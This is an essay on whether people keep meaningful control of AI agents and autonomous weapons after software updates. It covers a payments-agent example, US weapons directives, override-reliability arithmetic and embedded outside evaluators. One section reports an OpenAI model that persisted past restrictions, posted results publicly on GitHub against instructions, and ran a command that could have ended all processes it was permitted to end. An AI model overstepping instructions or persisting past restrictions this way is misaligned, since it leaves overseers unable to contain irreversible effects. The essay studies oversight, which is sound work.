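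Tracing requires that at least one person who designs, deploys or uses the system understands, or is in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also realise that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but consider its use the commanders' business, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. None of them meets both requirements. An update can easily divide understanding and responsibility in the same way. The provider's engineers may know that the new agent misreads invoices with credit notes but assume that customers check them, while the clerk accepts responsibility for the payments but trusts the agent's reading of those invoices.

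Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues later added that people and AI systems need compatible representations of the task and the situation. The clerk and the agent don't have to represent an invoice in the same way. But if she takes "rejected" to mean cancelled and the agent's program treats it as postponed, her attempt to intervene will fail.

### The argument from changed behaviour

Put together, these ideas suggest that an update can take away a person's control without touching any of her switches.

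1. To control what happens through a decision, a person must be able to foresee roughly what the decision will bring about.
2. A behaviour change can make that foresight false without her knowing.
3. So a person who is unaware of the change can lose meaningful control while every switch still works.

Premise 1 is too strong if it requires a person to foresee each result. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mention someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin. She can't predict how the coin will land, but she knows that she is relying on chance and has to answer for the outcome. She also foresees the range of outcomes and their odds. The clerk is in the same position if she knows that the agent gets about one payment in fifty wrong and accepts that risk. She is not in that position if she believes that clean invoices are safe when they no longer are. The premise is plausible if it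 requires only that a person foresee the likely outcomes and the rough odds of the bad ones.

Premise 2 is an empirical claim. Bansal and colleagues' game supports it, since workers lost money by relying on outdated expectations of Marvin. The premise is only that a change *can* have this effect. If the new version makes errors only on invoices the clerk opens anyway, her expectations still serve her well enough. A change can also make her wrong about what her own actions do, as when "reject" starts to postpone payments.

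The conclusion follows only if no other person or safeguard makes up for the clerk's false expectation. If a colleague reviews every invoice with a credit note, her mistake about those invoices does no harm. She also loses control only over the payments she wrongly trusts, which she could stop but has no reason to think she should. She can still stop the agent if, for example, a supplier phones to report a wrong payment.

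It also matters whether the clerk could have known about the change. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that a pilot should check the systems he will rely on, or have someone check them for him, and may be to blame for an accident if he skips a check he could have made. Similarly, if the clerk received a change notice and didn't read it, she had the means of control and neglected them. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also hold that designers must not make such checks impossible or unduly difficult. A provider that updates its agent without notice breaks that duty, so the argument is most convincing for unannounced updates.

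### Knowing how a system works and knowing what it will do

Most drivers control their cars without being able to explain how the brakes work. This is a good objection to requiring overseers to understand a system's inner workings, but not to requiring them to know what the system will do. Drivers know that pressing the pedal will stop the car, and roughly how soon. If an overnight software update made the stopping distance a third longer, a mechanic who understood the brakes would be as likely as any other driver to hit the car in front, unless he had heard about the change.

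Knowing how something works helps in unfamiliar situations. A driver who knows that brakes rely on friction can guess that they may overheat on a long descent. This kind of knowledge is much less useful for a retrained language model, because the clerk needs to know about the model's new errors, and those show up only when someone tests it.

A more serious objection is that reliable results may matter more than anyone's understanding. Suppliers would presumably prefer an agent that nobody understands to one the clerk knows well if it paid more of them correctly. Reliability already takes priority over understanding in parts of aviation. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven note that pilots normally defer to collision avoidance systems in split-second emergencies, although they can override them.

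The objection gives a company a reason to hand over some decisions, but a good outcome doesn't mean the clerk controlled the decision. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that people can also have control when the outcome is bad. A commander who carries out an unlawful attack by knowingly using a weapon that can't comply with the laws of war has meaningful control of the weapon and is guilty for that reason.

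A company that relies on a system's results rather than an understanding of how it works also has to measure those results again after each update, and someone has to know which situations the measurements cover. Users of the wolf classifier could not have learned from its excellent record how it would classify huskies in snow.

### Whether someone else can do the understanding

Someone other than the user can have the understanding that tracing requires. A company could have control by appointing an engineer to study each update, learn its weaknesses and take responsibility for wrong payments.

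Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a military version of this idea, proposed by Roorda, who argues that commanders who follow NATO's targeting procedures keep enough control over an autonomous weapon even if nobody supervises the attack itself. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that control doesn't have to be close to the event in time or place, but they doubt that following a procedure ensures understanding. They cite Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, who says that before using such a weapon a general would have to weigh factors including its accuracy, its ability to comply with the law in that particular place, the enemy's chances of tampering with its software, and whether the staff could deactivate it immediately. A general can follow the procedure without being able to judge any of these.

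The engineer's understanding helps only with decisions he can make or influence in time. He could program the payment gateway to hold every invoice with a credit note, and then the clerk wouldn't need to know about them. If he leaves those invoices to her, she has to learn what he knows before the payments go out.

Wood argues that a system can be under meaningful human control even when nobody can guide or override it. He calls such systems "off-the-loop" and objects that requiring live supervision amounts to banning them. In his view, people can exercise control beforehand by limiting where and how the system operates and tying each deployment to a human decision. He distinguishes "will-extending" systems, which carry out what the user has decided, from "will-offloading" ones.

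His example is an office thermostat. A smart version learns to keep the room at whatever temperature feels like 72°F to its owner. One day the owner wears a thick sweater, so the thermostat cools the room, although a visiting colleague has a medical condition that makes cold dangerous. The thermostat doesn't respond to the owner's moral reason to keep the room warm, so it seems to fail the tracking condition. Wood replies that the owner controls it all the same and has simply forgotten his colleague. (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven could partly agree, since they don't claim that every system under meaningful control does the right thing.)

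Wood's case is convincing because the owner knows how the thermostat behaves. Suppose the manufacturer changed it overnight to adjust for the owner's clothes instead of keeping the room at 72°F. He remembers his colleague and sets the thermostat to 72°F as usual, but the room gets cold anyway. The setting no longer carries out his decision, even though he forgot nothing. Limits that people set in advance can therefore replace supervision only while those people know what the limits do. Limits outside the system, such as the cap at the payment gateway, are safer in this respect.

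### Weapons that change in service

A false expectation about how a weapon will behave can kill people, and nobody can reverse an attack. Some weapons may learn while in use. Miller (2025), in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)*, notes that, other things being equal, these are less predictable than weapons that don't learn, because their designers haven't programmed all their responses in advance. Other weapons change through software updates, as the payments agent does.

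The main American policy is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* notes that this phrase has no agreed definition. The US government said in 2016 that the phrase was vague on purpose, because the right level depends on the circumstances.

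The directive is more specific about changes, requiring the armed services to test any made after a weapon's initial operational testing. They must also watch for changes in the design or operating environment that call for further tests, so the duty covers drifting inputs as well as updates. Senior officials must reapprove a modified autonomous weapon if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it. They must do so before formal development and again before the military fields the weapon. Semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets an operator has selected, are exempt from this review, as are some operator-supervised defensive systems.

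The directive also requires training for each system and an interface that trained operators can readily understand. The department's ethical principles for AI, which the directive incorporates, call for relevant personnel to have "an appropriate understanding of the technology". But the stated aim of the extra tests is to give confidence that the weapon will still avoid unintended engagements and resist interference. A modified weapon might pass such tests while its operators still expect it to behave as it did before. A checker should therefore ask whether people trained on the old version took part in the retest, and what they expected the weapon to do.

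These rules may soon change. In a June 2026 memorandum, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), the memorandum calls for fielded systems to be "robust, steerable, controllable" and aims to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. Senator Ruben Gallego warned against any revision that shortened testing or curtailed human judgment, according to his office. The deadline passed in early September, but the Pentagon doesn't appear to have published a new version.

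A separate memo on weapons against drones, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on 28 September, suggests how faster approval might work. The services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Lawyers should finish their reviews within ten days of receiving the information they need. Some details may differ in the corrected copy that Hegseth issued in November (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). The rule on repeat reviews makes sense for a new mounting bracket, but it is close to circular for retrained software, because the review may be the only way to find out whether the change creates new risk.

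### When an update makes a weapon legally new

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states that have joined it to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon. Pump Court Chambers, a group of British barristers, argues that a software update can make a weapon new in this sense if it alters how the weapon selects or engages targets. Using the same weapon in a different environment or against a different kind of target can also make it new. How much change is enough remains unsettled. The barristers advise arms manufacturers on these questions, so frequent reviews would bring them work.

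The campaigners at Article 36 reach much the same view for different reasons. They say an accepted weapon should be reviewed again if its sensors or software change, because software can fundamentally alter how people control it. The same applies when a military connects existing parts in a new way, for example if an armed drone that a person used to direct starts taking its targets from a separate computer.

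A legal review compares a weapon with existing law, so it doesn't necessarily check whether the operator understands the weapon. The organisation Article 36 therefore wants a new treaty obligation to ensure human control, which national reviewers would then apply. Without that obligation, a state could review every update without checking whether commanders know what has changed.

### Control in name only

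A person has only nominal control when they have a place in the process but no real basis for deciding. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven borrow the example of an operator who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on, launching an attack. He causes the attack, but he lacks the information and options to influence it in any useful way.

The 2023 US directive on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, allows weapons that attack without an operator's intervention if senior officials approve them, and its policy section does not contain the phrase "in the loop". CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* made the same point about the previous version. Yet American officials often answer concerns about autonomous weapons by saying that a human is always "in the loop", and in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*,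 one official said that the directive maintains this.

Military practice may also be moving away from the phrase "meaningful human control". According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the US military's revised targeting doctrine, approved in April 2026, foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The doctrine expects AI to shorten the time between detecting a target and firing, which would leave the people monitoring it less time to think. It also acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas.

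A human in the loop can be a safeguard. Just Security describes the Altius, an Anduril drone that could carry out a whole mission by itself, although an operator reportedly makes the final decision to attack. This gives the operator authority, but how much control he has depends on what he knows about how the current software recognises targets. If an update has made it more likely to mistake a tractor for an armoured vehicle and he doesn't know about the change, he may approve an attack on a farmer.

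### What a user must be able to predict

A usable standard can start from the decisions a person makes. For each one, she should be able to predict any outcome that would change her decision, and her predictions should hold for the version of the system now in use. The clerk needs to know that "reject" only postpones a payment, because if she knew that, she would press the stop button instead. She doesn't need to know whether the agent runs on one model or two.

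| Decision | What the clerk must predict | What a commander must predict |
|---|---|---|
| Letting the system act | Which kinds of payment go wrong, roughly how often, and what a mistake can cost | Which objects and people the weapon could take for targets, and where and when it may attack |
| Overriding one action | Whether the payment is cancelled, postponed or sent again | Whether the weapon will break off or look for another target |
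| Suspending the system | Which payments and delegated agents will continue | Whether the order will reach the weapon, and what it will do if not |

The less harm the organisation can accept, the more accurate the predictions must be. Suppose the new agent makes 400 payments a day and gets 2 per cent, or 8, wrong, and the company can accept an average of 2 wrong payments a day. The clerk then has to stop the other 6. If she recognises 90 per cent of the errors on invoices she opens, she must open the invoices for about 6.7 of the 8 wrong payments on average (6 ÷ 0.9). In a prediction test with 20 of the agent's errors, she would therefore need to predict about 17.

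In the invented results of her earlier prediction test, she expected only 14 of 20 wrong payments after reading the change notice. At that rate she would stop about 5 of the 8 wrong payments (8 × 0.7 × 0.9) and let 3 through, so she doesn't yet understand the new version well enough. She also wrongly suspected 4 of 20 correct payments, so she would spend time opening about 78 correct invoices a day.

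If she can't reach the required score, the company can give the decision to someone who can, or reduce how much anyone has to predict. Article 36 suggests the second approach for weapons, so that a weapon with a broad definition of its targets may operate only in a smaller area and for a shorter time. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven similarly suggest giving self-driving cars their own lanes if they can't deal safely with cyclists.

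In the payments office, 15 of every 20 errors fall on clean invoices with a credit note. If the gateway held all these invoices for a colleague, who processed them by hand without mistakes, only 2 wrong payments a day would remain. The company would stay within its limit even if the clerk caught none of them, until an update moved the errors to other invoices.

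## Deciding whether to continue, restrict, suspend or resume

After testing every step of an override, the payments company has five results. It must then decide whether to keep the agent in full use, restrict it, or stop it altogether. To do this, it needs a way to combine the results and a pass mark for the total.

### Setting the pass mark

The company should write down the pass mark before anyone sees the results. Otherwise, a manager who wants the new version and sees a total of 63 per cent can easily find reasons to set the pass mark at 60.

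The company can base the pass mark on the losses it can bear. Suppose it expects ten serious faults a year, each costing about €10,000 if nobody stops the agent in time, and can bear losses of €30,000 a year. People must then stop the agent in time for at least seven of the ten faults, so the pass mark is 70 per cent.

If the new version had only five such faults a year, the same limit would allow a pass mark of 40 per cent (5 × 0.6 × €10,000 = €30,000). The provider may well promise such an improvement, but the company should keep the old mark until it has its own record, because nobody can count a year's faults in the first weeks after an update.

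### Multiplying the five steps

The chance of a successful stop is the product of the chances of the five steps, each measured only in cases where the earlier steps succeeded:

P(stop) = P(notice) × P(judge | notice) × P(authority | both) × P(in time | all three) × P(safe halt | all four)

The vertical bar means "given". For example, if the clerk catches 34 of 40 planted errors, the company measures her judgement on those 34. Judging here means realising that the agent itself is faulty and has to be stopped, since rejecting one payment would leave it running.

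The figures below are invented. Those for noticing before and just after the update are the clerk's catch rates from the seeded-error tests.

| Situation | Notice | Judge | Authority | In time | Safe halt | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 74% |
| After the update | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.05 | 0.99 | 2% |
| With a cap on payment speed | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 43% |
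| With the cap and retraining | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 63% |

The switch is as reliable as it was before the update. A checker who looked only at the switch and the clerk's authority would calculate 97 per cent both before and after the update (0.98 × 0.99).

The order of repairs matters, because retraining the clerk without capping the speed would have raised the total only from 2 to 3 per cent. She would have noticed more errors but still acted too late.

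Even with both repairs, the total is below 70 per cent, so the agent stays in restricted use. Better judgement alone wouldn't be enough, since even a clerk who judged every case correctly would raise the total to only 69.9 per cent. If noticing and judging both returned to their old values, the total would be 70.5 per cent and the agent would pass.

Restricted use makes sense only if it limits the loss without relying on the clerk's attention. The gateway could, for example, let the agent pay known suppliers up to €500 and hold everything else for a colleague. Until such a limit is in place, a system that people can stop only 2 per cent of the time should be suspended.

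Somebody also needs the power to impose the restriction. Carlucci and colleagues searched AI developers' published safety frameworks and found a named role that could expand a model's use inside the company but none that could restrict it, though they note that such a role may exist without appearing in public documents.

### What the multiplication hides

The total looks more precise than it is. If the 0.80 for noticing comes from 32 catches in 40 planted errors, its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.68 to 0.92. The total could then be anywhere from 53 to 73 per cent, even if the other four figures were exact. The old version's total of 74 per cent was also uncertain, with a range of 65 to 84 per cent. A stricter company could require the lower end of the range to reach the pass mark, but at the same catch rate, the old version would then have needed a test with about 190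 planted errors to pass.

Some causes affect several steps at once. On a busy day, the clerk misses more errors and reacts more slowly. Suppose half of all days are busy. On quiet days she notices 95 per cent of errors and acts in time in 100 per cent of cases, while on busy days she notices 65 per cent and acts in time in 80 per cent. These figures average 0.80 and 0.90, as in the last row of the table, but people would stop the agent 83 per cent of the time on quiet days and only 45 per cent on busy ones. If three-quarters of the faults occurred on busy days, the overall chance of stopping the agent would be about 55 per cent. The company should run more of its tests on the kind of day when faults are most likely.

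The total also gives every fault the same weight. Of 100 faults, 95 might be duplicate payments of €200 and five might be changed bank details that cost €50,000 each. A company that stops 70 of the 100 loses €6,000 if the 30 it misses are all duplicates, but €255,000 if they include the five changed bank details. Severe faults therefore need their own tests and a higher pass mark.

The method works here because the company can plant wrong payments and count what happens. Carlucci and colleagues rejected it as a way to assess the risk that an AI laboratory loses control of its own agents. There is no established way to divide such an event into steps, no catastrophic case has occurred from which to estimate a rate, and tests of what models are inclined to do are still immature.

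### Working without the agent

A company can suspend the agent for long only if it can pay suppliers some other way. It can test this by switching the agent off for a set period, such as three working days at the end of a month. The agent's summaries and its warnings about duplicates should be switched off too, because they would also be unavailable in a real suspension. An observer records when the first payment goes out, how many payments are wrong, how fast the backlog grows and whose help the clerk needs.

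The workload may be larger than the company expects. If a payment takes three minutes by hand, 400 payments take 20 hours, which is a day's work for about three people. If only 100 are due that day, the clerk can make those alone in five hours and postpone the rest, but only until the postponed invoices fall due too. The trial should therefore last as long as a suspension might. The company should also repeat it, because staff leave and those who stay forget how to make payments by hand.

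The trial also helps determine how much evidence should justify a suspension. Suppose a day of paying by hand costs €1,000 more than using the agent, and a faulty agent would lose €20,000 a day. Suspending is cheaper on average once the chance of a fault exceeds 5 per cent (1,000 ÷ 20,000). But if nobody can pay by hand, a day's suspension might cost €10,000 in late fees and missed deliveries, which raises the threshold to 50 per cent. So a company that has practised working without the agent can justify suspending it on much weaker evidence.

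At a threshold of 5 per cent, as many as 19 out of 20 suspensions could turn out to be unnecessary. The clerk's manager has to accept this in advance. The calculation should also include losses to other people, such as a supplier who can't pay wages because his money went to the wrong account.

### Conditions for resuming

As the backlog grows, so does the pressure to switch the agent back on. The company should therefore set the conditions for resuming before it ever suspends the agent:

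1. Someone has found the cause.
2. Testers have shown that the correction works.
3. The overseers know what went wrong and what has changed.
4. Someone outside the team that wants the agent back has signed off.

Engineers often can't find out why a language model misreads a document, but they may be able to identify which documents it misreads. If it fails on invoices with a credit note, the gateway can hold those while the agent pays the rest. If the engineers can't identify which documents are affected, the company should return to a version that passed.

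To test the correction, the team replays the case that led to the suspension. One clean replay proves little, since the agent may respond differently each time. If the correction has not worked and the fault still appears in one run out of five, ten replays will all be clean about 11 per cent of the time (0.8¹⁰). With twenty replays, the figure is about 1 per cent. The correction is also a behaviour change, so the company has to repeat the tests of any steps the change may have affected.

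The overseers need a new change notice and, if the errors now occur in different places, another prediction test. The finance director may want the agent back to avoid late fees, so someone else, such as the head of internal audit, could decide whether to resume it, as long as she sees the failed tests as well as the successful ones and can refuse without asking the finance director.

The agent can regain its powers in stages. Zhu and Cai propose "justified delegation", widening what an agent may do only where the evidence supports it. This includes evidence that its authority is limited, failures can be detected, recovery is safe and human control is properly adjusted. They offer this as a guide rather than a certifiable score. The payments agent might at first only prepare transfers, then send small ones, and regain access to bank details last.

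### A suspension at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company suspended one of its models and later restored it. The model could work alone for very long periods, and OpenAI had given some staff monitored access to it. It then took unwanted actions that the company's existing tests had not revealed. Earlier models usually gave up and returned to the user when they met a restriction, which had in effect been a safeguard, but this model often kept trying.

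In one internal evaluation, OpenAI told the model to post its results only on Slack, the company's messaging system. The model instead followed a public benchmark's instructions to submit results on GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but stopping the model could not make the results private again, because other participants had already seen the submission and several later record entries cite it.

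After incidents like this, OpenAI paused internal access and made four kinds of change:

- It built new tests from the failures it had seen.
- It trained the model to remember instructions during long tasks, after finding that its models did this less well when a task went on for a long time.
- It added a monitor that examines the whole course of a task, because a series of steps can lead to a forbidden result even if each step looks acceptable. The monitor can pause the work and alert the user.
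- It made it easier for users to inspect long sessions and see what the model had done.

OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low severity. It then restored limited access. The first safeguards were deliberately conservative, and OpenAI later adjusted them to reduce unnecessary interruptions.

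This is a good example of using real failures to decide what to test before resuming. But OpenAI doesn't say how many actions the safeguards caught or missed, so outsiders can't compare the result with a pass mark. One command they missed would have ended every process the model had permission to end on that machine, but it caused no damage because it timed out. The incident would be minor if severity were rated by actual damage, but might not be if it were rated by the damage the command could have done.

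The post also doesn't name anyone outside the model's team who approved its return. On a smaller scale, when the monitor pauses a session, the user decides whether to continue and probably wants the task finished. Later adjustments that reduce interruptions could let more unwanted actions through, so each one needs another replay.

OpenAI reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the weeks since access had returned. This claim concerned the restored internal use, so it doesn't contradict the Hugging Face breach, which began in a test and which the company disclosed a day after the post. But a successful return in one setting is weak evidence of how a company's agents behave elsewhere.

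### Self-certification and outside evaluators

OpenAI judged its own safeguards, and most companies that use AI do the same. Insiders know the system, can repeat a test the same afternoon and don't have to protect secrets from each other. Waiting for an outsider could prolong a suspension that is doing harm. But insiders have an interest in the result, and they may not notice how much that interest affects a close decision.

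In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. Outside reviewers are most useful in cases like this, where the result is close to a threshold the company set itself.

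Outside evaluators also need to see more than the finished model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend as much on the procedures around a model as on the model itself, including whether monitoring covers every deployment and how the company responds to worrying behaviour. Apollo was preparing to do this kind of work, so it had an interest in the argument. But the argument also applies to the payments office, where an outsider who tested only the agent would learn nothing about the clerk.

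### The promise of embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the evaluators would have "employee-like access". According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted them to publish key findings "without editorial control". Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publication. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval rights over full reports.

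By late November, Anthropic and OpenAI had both agreed terms with some evaluators. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* gives METR's terms at Anthropic. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe two of the four arrangements at OpenAI. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes more of Apollo's terms.

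| Evaluator | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, with roughly the same systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, but no customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Anthropic can't veto findings. It can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, within an agreed scope | OpenAI can request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo needs OpenAI's formal confirmation, or its own proof, to publish what employees tell it. |
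| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December, with OpenAI deciding on requests for more access | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results on models used only inside the company. |

METR's arrangement comes fairly close to the September promise. The programme at OpenAI is narrower, and Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to employees and none could read internal Slack messages. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had fired, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise". OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen these relationships.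 Mowshowitz welcomes the programme because nobody forced OpenAI to start it, but agrees that it falls short of the promise.

Slack messages can help an evaluator check an override by showing whether people hesitated to stop a system, or whether a manager told them to wait. An evaluator who sees only model outputs and formal documents would miss this.

When a company gives reviewers more access, it can also have more to redact. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic shared extensive internal data, then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk. By contrast, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) used only the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed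 the review but redacted nothing.

According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them by saying the details were commercially sensitive and could also help other companies speed up. He also said the assessment was separate from the embedded-evaluator commitment, so it isn't a test of the new terms.

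Business ties are another weakness. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they examine or depend on it financially. But the first embedded evaluator Anthropic named was the consulting firm Accenture, which it pays for the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has published an open letter arguing against such ties. Accenture is probably too large to depend on Anthropic, but it still has a commercial reason to stay on good terms with it. OpenAI gives Transluce the use of computing power, equipment and workspace for its pilot, but no other payment.

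An independent evaluator may have little effect on whether a system returns to use. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such work may achieve little if its findings have little influence on companies' decisions. These arrangements are voluntary, but laws could make some checks compulsory, such as the shutdown demonstrations proposed in California. In June, Amodei called for mandatory outside testing and an agency able to block or withdraw dangerous models, according to The Decoder.

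The current assessments also leave much of the override untested. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists work on models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring, but no drill testing whether OpenAI's staff can halt a model in time.

The payments company can arrange a smaller outside check itself. An auditor could choose the errors to plant and the day of the drill, read the raw records and recalculate the total. The auditor shouldn't also sell or install the agent. One of Transluce's terms is also worth copying. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive Transluce's full findings without redactions. A similar report would let the payments company's board see the evidence without making any of it public. If the auditor's total was below 70 per cent and the company's was above it, the agent could stay in restricted use until they had explained the difference.
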